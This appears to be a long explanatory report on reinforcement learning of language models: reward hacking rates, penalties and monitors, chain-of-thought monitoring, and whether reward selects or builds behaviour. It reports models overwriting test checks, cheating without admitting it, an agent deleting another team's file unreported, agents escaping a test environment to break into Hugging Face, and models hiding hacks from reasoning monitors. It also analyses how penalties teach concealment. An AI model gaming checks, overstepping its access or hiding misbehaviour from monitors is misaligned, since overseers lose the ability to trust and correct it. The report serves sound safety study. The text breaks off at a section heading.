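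An automatic check involves no opinion and is exact about whatever it checks. But a correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, and a passed test covers only the inputs in the test. The model must also be unable to change the check. *Steering RL Training* describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that practised programming exercises in a setting where its code could overwrite the function that ran the tests. Nobody prompted it to cheat or trained it on examples of cheating. In every run the researchers observed, it learned to overwrite the function within about 80 to 100 steps, and then did so 79% of the time.

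Developers combine these sources. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) lists human feedback, verifiable rewards and model grading among the model's training methods. DeepSeek trained R1, the 2025 successor to R1-Zero, using rule-based checks for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for general requests. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that after an incident in July 2026, described below, OpenAI began expanding its graders to judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. Under the new grading, a model can also earn reward by recognising that a task is broken, asking what an unclear task means, or stopping without doing harm.

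Combining scores creates other problems. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and adds a small bonus for clear writing. On a hard problem, all eight attempts in a group may be wrong, so their scores differ only in the bonus. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which turns these small differences into advantages as large as those between right and wrong answers, and the whole update then trains the model on style. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoids this. *RightDiff* found a similar weakness in simply adding rewards together, because the judge could still get points for plausible commentary after picking the wrong winner.

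### How often models hack their rewards

Measured rates vary enormously from one model and one test to another. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ran 44 model versions through 60 episodes each of a coding test. The agents cheated in 64.4% of episodes, nearly always by writing a special case into the code and only eight times by changing the test file. The test contained a conflict that an honest agent could point out, and the study recorded how often each agent did so:

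| Model | Release | Cheated | Disclosed the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 76.7% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 86.7% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 96.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 1.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0% | 96.7% |

Cheating and disclosure can occur in the same episode. Claude Opus 4.8 must have done both in at least 47% of its episodes, since its rates of cheating and disclosure add up to 147%. The agents cheated about as often when the prompt threatened them with shutdown (61.4% of episodes) as when it applied no pressure (64.7%).

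In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published hacking rates from 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. One agent, asked to free space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated in the coding test, hacked in 4.1% of Gray Swan's cases, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported. The two results are compatible even if the scenarios were equally tempting, because a model with a true cheating rate of up to about 5% could plausibly cheat in none of the coding test's 60 cases.

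These rates measure how finished models behave in tests, but they don't show which training rewards produced the behaviour or how much of the recent improvement comes from better graders.

### What a penalty reaches

A training program can penalise a hack only if a grader detects it. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for completing a task. If it obeys a safety rule, it succeeds 20% of the time, for an average of 0.2. If it breaks the rule, it always succeeds, but loses 2 points when a monitor catches it. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, breaking the rule averages 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4. This is higher than the average for obeying, so training makes violations more common, even as the total penalty grows.

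If s is the success rate of an agent that complies and P is the penalty, breaking the rule pays until the chance of detection exceeds

(1 − s) / P.

In the example, the threshold is 0.8 / 2, or 40%. Doubling the penalty halves it to 20%. Giving the agent tools or easier tasks, so that it succeeds 60% of the time while complying, has the same effect.

Larger penalties may do less in practice than this arithmetic suggests, because GRPO rescales the rewards. If seven attempts in a group of eight earn 1 and the monitor catches the eighth, the eighth's rescaled reward is −2.65, the same as for any lone failure among eight, whether the penalty is 2 or 200. *TAP* (2026) makes this point about agents that can check for a hazard before they act. Groups in which nothing goes wrong contain no penalty, and training on them keeps reinforcing the habit of skipping the check. Even with the negative rewards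 multiplied by 4 or 8, most episodes in risky settings ended in a violation, and the agents rarely checked.

### Rules as obstacles

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) makes a general argument about an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If breaking the rule still earns more on average than following it, training can favour an agent that treats safety rules as obstacles to get around. A person who read the same rules in good faith would take them as evidence of what their author wanted, and would apply them to cases the monitor can't see.

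Baum argues that, even if no grader reads the reasoning, the same incentive favours motivated reasoning, in which the agent reasons its way to a conclusion that earns reward. This could happen because basic GRPO gives the reasoning the same advantage as the rest of the attempt. Suppose that in half the attempts the model reads the rule plainly and complies, earning an average reward of 0.2, while in the other half it finds a reason why the rule doesn't apply and breaks it, earning an average of 0.4. The overall average is 0.3, so before any rescaling, the excuse has an average advantage of +0.1 and the plain reading has one of −0.1.

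Baum wrote with a July 2026 incident in mind. AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they searched for solutions and details of the scoring. Baum considers the incident a consequence of training that centres on reward.

The argument assumes that training will find the behaviour that earns more reward, which may not happen. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes three conditions. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would tend to learn the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner does it. Baum's comparison of payoffs shows only that an incentive is present.

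The comparison also treats rule-breaking on one kind of task as separate from everything else the model learns. A network shares its weights across tasks, so training it to respect rules in conversation could also make it more careful on work tasks. Baum replies that a model that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to respect rules in only one. An Anthropic study described by Hochberg gives this some support. The models in the study had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and standard safety training restored good behaviour in chat-like tests but not on agentic tasks.

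Other experiments support parts of the argument. *Why do models task game* (2026) found that whether the language model DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability, as one would expect if it weighs the chance of detection. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) rewarded models for a behaviour and then instructed them to avoid it, and the models produced plausible justifications for breaking the instruction. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, found that a model trained only to imitate another model's written reasoning can also pick up this habit of justification.

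Baum's strongest claim is that under current methods more training can make a system less safe, because the system gets better at evading the monitor. That follows if the monitor stays the same while the agent improves. The low cheating rates of recent Claude models suggest that more training doesn't have to make a system less safe, although a model's behaviour in what it recognises as a test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Hochberg points out that the break-in does not establish that training against a monitor had selected for concealment. The agents did disguise some commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined, because they mistakenly believed the scorer would audit them.

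### Penalising what a model writes

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor that reads it can catch cheating that the finished work conceals. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Monitoring*, used one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to read the reasoning of stronger models as they worked on coding tasks. This could be far more effective than looking at actions and outputs alone. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the usual name for written reasoning.)

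The researchers then made the monitor part of the reward, so that the model lost points when its reasoning revealed a hack. A little of this training made the models both more capable and better behaved. With more of it, they kept cheating but stopped revealing their intent. A model can avoid the penalty by giving up the hack, but then it loses the reward for passing the tests. It can avoid the penalty and keep that reward by leaving the hack out of its reasoning. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on reasoning and accept some loss of performance, which they called a "monitorability tax". In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz proposed the rule that developers should train only on the final output, and never on the signals they use to detect misbehaviour.

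Google broke this rule by accident in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, language about hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

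If hacks rose in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became roughly 126 by the end. About 11 of the original 100 went unmentioned, compared with about 46 of the later 126. Openly discussed hacks therefore fell from about 89 to 80, so anyone who judged progress by the frequency of hacking-related language would have seen a drop of about a tenth while hacking increased.

Google also did a comparison run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less. It is weaker evidence that the penalty increased hacking, because the ordinary reward for passing could have done that on its own. Baker and colleagues penalised the reasoning on purpose, while Google did so by mistake in a different model. In both cases the model kept hacking but became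 less open about it.

### When penalties work

Hochberg offers a simple model of when a penalty restores honest work and when it teaches concealment. The agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a way that the monitor is less likely to detect, or report that the task is impossible. A successful attempt earns 1, and the penalty takes that reward away if the monitor catches the agent cheating. For illustration, suppose honest effort costs 0.2, cheating costs 0.05, and hiding it costs another 0.05. The monitor catches 80% of open cheating and 20% of hidden cheating. The average payoffs are then:

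| Action | Without a penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Giving up on an impossible task | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Hidden cheating | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Without the penalty, open cheating earns the most reward on every task. With it, honest work earns the most on tasks that the agent knows it can do. On impossible tasks, the agent switches to hidden cheating, and the monitor flags only 20% of attempts instead of 80%, so the penalty seems to have worked. An agent that is unsure whether a task is possible also switches to hidden cheating once it puts the chance that the task is impossible above 12.5%, because honest work then earns less than 0.70 on average. The monitor would have to catch more than 90% of hidden cheating to make it less rewarding than giving up.

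Impossible tasks are a practical concern. The July test contained 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board they used to coordinate.

A penalty on top of the lost reward can help only if the monitor flags hidden cheating more often than it wrongly flags honest work. If it wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts in this example, the penalty has to be about 3.9 times the reward. The developer can't calculate that figure from the monitor's flags, because it depends on how much cheating the monitor misses. Very large penalties can also encourage systems to pretend to comply when the monitor makes mistakes. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models systems that can comply, go their own way, pretend to comply or escape control. In its worked example, with an error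 rate of 10%, genuine compliance does best only for penalties between about 0.12 and 0.56. Ignoring the rules does better below that range, and pretending does better above it, because compliant systems are still falsely accused and those that pretend are not.

So a penalty works best when the agent has an honest way to succeed, when violations are hard to hide, and when the monitor rarely flags honest work. In Hochberg's model, two other changes also help, and neither relies on catching the agent. One is to repair the flaw so that cheating earns no reward, whether or not the monitor detects it. The other is to reward honest reports that a task is impossible, as OpenAI's expanded graders do. In the example, a reward above 0.70 makes an honest report worth more than hidden cheating on tasks that the agent knows to be impossible. The developer then has to check some of the reports, since otherwise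 an agent unsure whether a task is possible would earn more by reporting than by trying.

Some developers choose not to penalise certain kinds of misbehaviour they detect. Hochberg reports that OpenAI leaves the rewards unchanged on training attempts that its misalignment monitors flag, because penalising them could teach models to hide misbehaviour. *Steering RL Training* compares penalties with screening, which removes flagged attempts from the update. Screening removes the reward for hacks that the monitor catches, but hacks that it misses still earn full reward, so screening, like penalties, can favour hacks that are hard to detect.

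Hochberg's test for concealment uses a separate monitor that plays no part in training or in choosing which version of the model to release. In the example, after the share of attempts at impossible tasks flagged by the training monitor had dropped to 20%, a separate monitor that could catch 60% of hidden cheating would still flag 60% of them. If the agent had really stopped cheating, both figures would fall to zero.

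## Does reward build new behaviour or select what was already there?

Training by reward starts from what a model already does, but how much it can change that behaviour varies. Networks that started with random weights have learned through reward to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level, with no human games to imitate. A language model starts with many behaviours it learned from text, so reward may only need to make some of them more frequent.

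Suppose a developer wants a model to help the user, but the model can earn the same reward in training either by trying to help or by trying to look helpful. In the three-answer example, the passing answer that was more common at the start gained the most. If reward mainly selects, the result here also depends on which disposition was more common in the base model, and so on the text the model learned from. If reward mainly builds, the training tasks matter more. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the risk that selection during post-training puts an assistant together from fragments of many speakers in the training text, including values that nobody intended it to have.

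Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and it concerns abilities rather than aims.

### Solving a problem at least once

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has a chance p of solving a given problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

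Take a test with two problems. Before training, a model solves the easier one in 20% of attempts and the harder one in 2%. After training, it solves the easier one in 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one. Its average scores are:

| Attempts per problem (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training has quadrupled the score on a single attempt, but with nine or more attempts the untrained model does better. A crossover like this suggests that the trained model became more reliable at some solutions it already had and lost others. If training had mainly added new solutions, the trained model would stay ahead however many attempts each model got.

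In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models on mathematics, programming and problems involving images, before and after training by verifiable reward. The trained models did better with one attempt, but in almost every comparison the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, for example, a starting model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Six training algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems it could solve.

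A model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the starting model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. They also found that the starting models already gave reasonable probability to the reasoning that the trained models used. They concluded that the trained models' abilities came from the starting models and were limited by them.

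Those limits depend on the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof, but reply that their starting models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number for a developer to run. So pass@k shows how rare a solution was before training, not whether the model had the ability at all. A training run that makes only eight attempts per problem will usually miss a solution that turns up once in a thousand.

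### How solid the crossovers are

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, checked whether published crossovers could be due to chance. Researchers usually calculate the score for every k from the same set of attempts, so the errors at neighbouring points are correlated, and separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang counted a crossover only if a confidence band for the whole curve showed both an early gain and a later loss. Of nine public models tested with ordinary limits on answer length, one narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for the number of tests. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used, and all four had curves that visibly crossed.

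The limit on answer length can create or hide a crossover. An attempt that runs out of tokens before answering counts as a failure, and models run out more often before reward training than after it. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the starting model for DeepScaleR-1.5B ran out in 31% of attempts, compared with 12% for the trained model, and the curves did not cross. They crossed at both 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, but only the crossover at 32,000 had statistical support.

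Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 competition problems with the longer limit. The two with 1.5 billion weights had genuine crossovers. One of them, DeepScaleR, gained 7.6 percentage points on one attempt and lost 2.0 at 128 attempts. The two with 7 billion weights showed no reliable loss.

The genuine losses came from a few problems. Before training, the starting model for ProRL, the other small model, solved each of two problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one 105 times and the other not at all. The small trained models improved on hard problems on average, but they stopped solving about 3% of the competition problems altogether, typically because they kept returning to the same wrong answer. On one geometry problem, a trained model answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts, although in its reasoning it had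 found the overlap that leads to the correct answer, 179/250. Yang also gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to each of nine such problems, and it finished correctly only 17% of the time.

Yang ran a controlled comparison, training copies of one starting model in different ways and testing them on 3,000 new problems. Four copies trained with GRPO fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts per problem, and at 4,096 attempts they still solved 10 to 17 fewer problems. Only one of these crossovers met Yang's full standard. A copy trained to imitate reference solutions stayed ahead throughout and solved 24 more problems than the starting model at 4,096 attempts. The losses under GRPO were much smaller than the gains on a single attempt, which reached 23 percentage points in one run. But even at 4,096 attempts, there was no sign that GRPO had added more solutions than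 it removed.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that a loss of this kind is unavoidable under certain assumptions. In Liu's model, a language model draws on a set of strategies, and training changes only how often it uses each one. The chance of solving problem x is

p(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · q(x, j),

where wⱼ is the probability of using strategy j and q(x, j) is that strategy's chance of solving the problem. The probabilities have to add up to 1. If every strategy is the only one that can solve some problem, any change in the mix takes probability from at least one strategy and makes its special problems harder.

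Suppose one strategy always solves 70% of the problems, another always solves the remaining 30%, and the model starts by using them equally. Its score on one attempt is 50%. Training it to use the first strategy 90% of the time raises this to 66%. With two attempts per problem, the old and new mixes both score 75%, and with three, the old mix scores 88% and the new one 78%.

The theorem doesn't hold if some strategy is nearly as good as every specialist on the specialist's own problems. Training can then shift probability to this generalist without making any problem harder. Even if a few problems do become harder, the curves need not cross unless the hardest problems are among them. The theorem also assumes that training changes neither the list of strategies nor their success rates, which matters more here. Liu concludes that reinforcement can't widen the range of problems a model can solve,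 but this almost follows from the assumption that training only reweights existing strategies. The theorem explains why selecting among those strategies can make some problems harder, but it can't show that training does nothing else.

### Evidence of new abilities

GRPO gets no signal when every attempt fails, so a model learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem, picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what it could solve, and trained it briefly on worked solutions written by a teacher model. Then they used GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the cycle three times.

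Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary training by reward lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed on 538 problems in total, and 226 of these became solvable. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so 38 problems that the starting models had solved must have become unsolved. Some changes in both directions would occur by chance if the same model tried again.

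The teacher supplied worked solutions that the model hadn't found on its own, and reward then made the new methods reliable. Cai and colleagues present this as reinforcement learning that goes beyond the base model, but the result fits what Yue and colleagues found about imitation, and it doesn't show how much reward could have done alone.

Stronger evidence that reward builds new behaviour comes from agents that work in many steps. *KARL* (2026) describes how the software company Databricks trained models to search large document collections. After three rounds of training on biomedical reports, one attempt by the trained model scored as well as the best of eight attempts by the starting model, and the best of two attempts beat the starting model's best of sixteen. On a different search task, the starting model failed all 16 attempts at some questions. Databricks left these questions out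 of the training, but the trained model solved 37.2% of them at least some of the time.

Failing sixteen attempts is weak evidence that a model can't do a task, since a model with a 1% chance on each attempt will fail all sixteen 85% of the time. Many of Yang's curves crossed only after 20 or more attempts. The results do show a large practical change, however, and selection could produce one when a task has many steps. Suppose a search takes 50 steps, all of which must go right, and the starting model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the search in about 0.5% of attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 98%, the model completes 36%. Each good step was already common before training, but the model finished the search so rarely that a user would have said it couldn't do it. Whether reward has selected or built a behaviour can therefore depend on whether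 one looks at single steps or the whole task.

### Where training changes an answer

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked at single tokens, the smallest steps in a model's output. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO raised its single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The researchers then had the trained and untrained models write answers together. At every step, a program compared the two models' most probable next tokens. If they matched, the program drew a token from the untrained model's probabilities, and if they differed, it used the trained model's most probable token. They differed at about 4% of tokens, or roughly 250 in an average answer of 6,200. The combination scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval 77% to 109%). The same procedure recovered at least 86% of the gain for three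 pairs of models on an easier set of problems.

The trained model nearly always began its answers with "Alright, I have this problem". Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the gain came from this opening, and how much from later choices:

| How the program produced the answer | Accuracy on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.0% |
| Untrained model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
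| Same opening, then the untrained model's own favourite wherever the two models disagreed | 14.7% |
| Trained model's favourite wherever the two models disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The word "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain. It has no mathematical content, so it probably cues a more careful style that the model had already learned. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that traces such openings to the model's training data. This is a clear case of reward selecting behaviour that was already there.

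Later choices contributed more, another 5.2 percentage points, and are harder to describe. The trained model wrote "Wait" almost six times per answer, often before checking a result, while the untrained model hardly used the word. But when Zhang and colleagues made the untrained model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its accuracy fell to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up only about 2%. The improvement depended on having the right word at the right point, and no simple rule the researchers tried could reproduce that.

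Making the untrained model's most likely answers even more likely was also not enough. Zhang and colleagues tried this, and on the AIME problems it did no better overall than always taking the model's most likely token. Training had changed how the model ranked some tokens, as well as strengthening existing rankings. The borrowed choices also helped without the narrowing that usually comes with training by reward. Given 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained and untrained models each solved about 61%.

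Most of the improvement came from a small share of decisions, and the untrained model could write the rest of a much better answer once the trained model had supplied them. But the 4% figure doesn't measure how much training mattered, because each borrowed token affects everything written after it, and the combined answers were nearly twice as long as the untrained model's. The program also had to use the trained model at every step to determine where to borrow.

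The experiment measured only skill. A mathematics problem has the same correct answer whether a model is disposed to find the truth, please the user or earn reward, so the scores could not show whether the model's aims had changed. Changing a few decisions might redirect a model's aims as effectively as it redirects its reasoning, but finding out would require a different test.

### Selecting a character

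In *The Persona Selection Model*, the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea of selection to character. To predict how a story continues, a base model has to track what the people in it believe and want. The researchers propose that the model learns to simulate a vast range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. A chatbot's user is mainly dealing with this character, whose traits largely determine what the chatbot does. On this view, rewarding an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

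The strongest version of the idea is that training works as evidence about who the Assistant is, much as Korbak and colleagues treated reward as evidence for updating a prior. Suppose the base model gives 99% weight to a conscientious Assistant and 1% to one that cuts corners, and the corner-cutter is ten times as likely to give a certain answer. If training worked exactly like updating beliefs, reinforcing one such answer would raise the corner-cutter's weight to about 9%, two to about 50%, and three to about 91%. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong, but it shows how a few rewarded answers could have a wide effect.

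Several odd results fit the prediction. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also said there were 38 US states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. Training on insecure code can make a model express hostility towards humans. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training had included no examples of it doing so.

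In an example that bears more directly on goals, the researchers began the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for it with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and left the goal blank. The model filled in "making paperclips", the standard goal of a dangerous AI in stories and thought experiments. It's hard to see how any reward in post-training could have taught that, while the text Claude learned from contains it many times. The unfinished sentence required a secret goal, so the answer shows that the model draws on that text to portray an AI with a secret goal, but it is poor evidence that Claude pursues making paperclips.

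Changing the training text is a better test. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who added descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to one base model's training text and descriptions of well-behaved systems to another's. After post-training, the first assistant behaved worse and the second behaved better. Two developers could therefore give the same rewards to different base models and get assistants with different dispositions.

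### What researchers find inside the models

If post-training selects a character, the model should already be able to represent characters before post-training begins. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for this ability in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published copies saved at many stages of training. For a trait such as "evil", they had the model continue passages about a character who has the trait and passages about one who doesn't. They then subtracted the model's average internal activity in the second case from its average in the first. The result is a direction, and adding it to the model's internal activity while it writes makes the trait stronger.

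Such directions appeared within the first 0.22% of text-prediction training, and they still worked on the finished assistant. Most of the suppression of harmful traits happened during training on preferences between answers. The last stage, training by verifiable reward, changed little. The study covers only four traits, and one of them, humour, was hard to evoke even late in text-prediction training. It also measures how easily researchers can bring out a trait, not how the assistant behaves without intervention.

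Other studies point the same way. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could read emotional content as accurately from a base model's internal activity as from that of its post-trained versions. Lu and colleagues, whom Marks and colleagues cite, found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction also exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Marks and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence may be biased, because representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones learned later.

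### Behaviour that doesn't fit a character

Chatbots sometimes behave unlike any person. Advanced models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and strings of near-nonsense can make a model comply with a harmful request. Claude Haiku 4.5 said no when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a poor performance of the character, as when a novelist who is bad at physics writes a physicist. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any strange behaviour could count as a bad performance. However, they say that behaviour serving some purpose other than portraying the character would count against the theory.

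Another result suggests that post-training affects more than what the model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid. The message stopped before the result, and the model had to continue it as the user. In one version, the model gave an 88% probability to the side that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Across many versions, the base model usually gave the two sides about equal chances, as would be expected of a pure predictor of text. The Assistant's preferences may have come to affect everything the model writes, or the model as a whole may have acquired preferences of its own.

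Marks and colleagues don't claim to know whether reward builds new behaviour or selects what was already there. They are also unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour is explained by the Assistant, the character the network plays. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. Making the chatbot safe would then mean making the character's intentions safe. At the other extreme, which they call the shoggoth view after a monster from horror fiction, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. This view gets little support from what finished models write outside a conversation, which mostly looks like ordinary text prediction.

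### What heavier training might do

Part of the argument for selection is that post-training has added only a modest amount so far. Marks and colleagues expect this part to weaken as developers use more training by reward, because longer training gives a network more opportunity to learn purposeful behaviour that doesn't come from any character. Reward can produce such behaviour from nothing, as it did in the game-playing networks. Marks and colleagues also cite a study in which small language models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities that their base models lacked.

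Their other argument may hold for longer. Simulating a character is already a flexible way to pursue goals, so a network can adapt a character more easily than it can develop a separate mechanism, provided that a character from the training text could plausibly do what the reward demands. Holding a helpful conversation meets that condition, but controlling hundreds of factories from raw sensor readings might not. Marks and colleagues say they didn't notice the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though they describe this as an impression, not a measurement.

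Heavier training could also leave the characters much as they were and change when the network simulates each one. Marks and colleagues imagine a base model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers reward it for knowledgeable answers, but also for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to answer as Alice most of the time and as Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Both solutions earn the same reward, but in the second the system deceives its users even though neither character lies.

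## Why is success on training tasks taken as evidence of the goal?

When two solutions earn the same reward, the score can't show which one a network has learned. Developers often settle the matter by inference: the system does well on a great many tasks, so it has presumably learned the goal they had in mind. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. On the training tasks, the reward tracks the intended goal.
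2. The system earns high reward across many varied tasks.
3. The best explanation of this success is that the system pursues the intended goal.
4. Therefore it will pursue that goal on other tasks too.

Premise 1 often fails, as reward hacking shows. If it holds, and every reward in training was correct, the argument rests mainly on Premise 3, which depends on what other goals would have produced the same successes.

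### The case for the inference

Luck is easy to rule out. A system that chose at random among four options for each task would get twenty tasks in a row right about once in a trillion tries.

Developers can rule out memorising by testing the system on tasks they held out of training. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, cite a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems, so a network that had only stored the answers would fail on nearly all the others. This network could do new sums, so it must have learned some kind of rule.

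The rules a system learns in training also often apply to new situations as developers hope. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, to follow instructions in English, and it followed instructions in French too. Ngo and colleagues suggest that it had learned a representation of obedience that applied across languages.

Held-out tasks usually come from the same source as the training tasks, however, which limits what they can reveal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things will do equally well in those mazes, and in any new maze with red doors. They behave differently only in a maze with, say, a blue door and a red object that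 isn't a door. There, the agent that heads for red things may navigate just as skilfully, but to the red object instead of the door.

### What success does to the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a run of successes should change a developer's mind:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(successes | intended goal) / P(successes | proxy).

If both goals lead to success on every training task, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many tasks the system completes.

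Success on training tasks doesn't favor the intended goal over a proxy that would produce the same successes. This is easily overlooked because success does make the intended goal more probable. Suppose a developer starts out 98% sure that training will produce a system that can't do the tasks at all, and gives 1% each to the intended goal and the proxy. After a long run of successes, the intended goal and the proxy have each risen to 50%, and further successes can't raise either probability.

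If the proxy sometimes leads to failure, each success favours the intended goal a little. With a failure rate of 1%, the odds after 300 independent successes are 1/0.99³⁰⁰, or about 20 to 1, for a developer who started at even odds. The result depends heavily on the failure rate:

| Share of tasks on which the proxy fails | Odds for the intended goal after 300 successes | Successes needed for 20 to 1 |
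|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | No number is enough |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 | About 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.35 to 1 | About 3,000 |
| 1% | 20 to 1 | About 300 |
| 10% | 53 trillion to 1 | 29 |

Suppose a system pursuing a proxy goal would fail 1% of training tasks, while one pursuing the intended goal would fail none. A developer who initially thought the proxy was 100 times as likely as the intended goal would still think it about 5 times as likely after 300 successes in a row.

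The figures in the table also hold only if a system with the intended goal never fails. Suppose it fails 5% of tasks for lack of skill, and a system with the proxy goal fails 5% for the same reason plus 1% of the rest. Each success still multiplies the odds in favor of the intended goal by 1.01, but each failure multiplies them by 0.84, which cancels about 17 successes. Reaching 20 to 1 then typically takes about 3,500 tasks. A developer who looked at which tasks the system failed, and how, could learn much more from the same results.

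Training has the same limit as the tests, which both the correct answer and the trick passed. The rewards themselves favour the intended goal over the proxy only on tasks where the proxy scores worse.

### Why variety matters more than number

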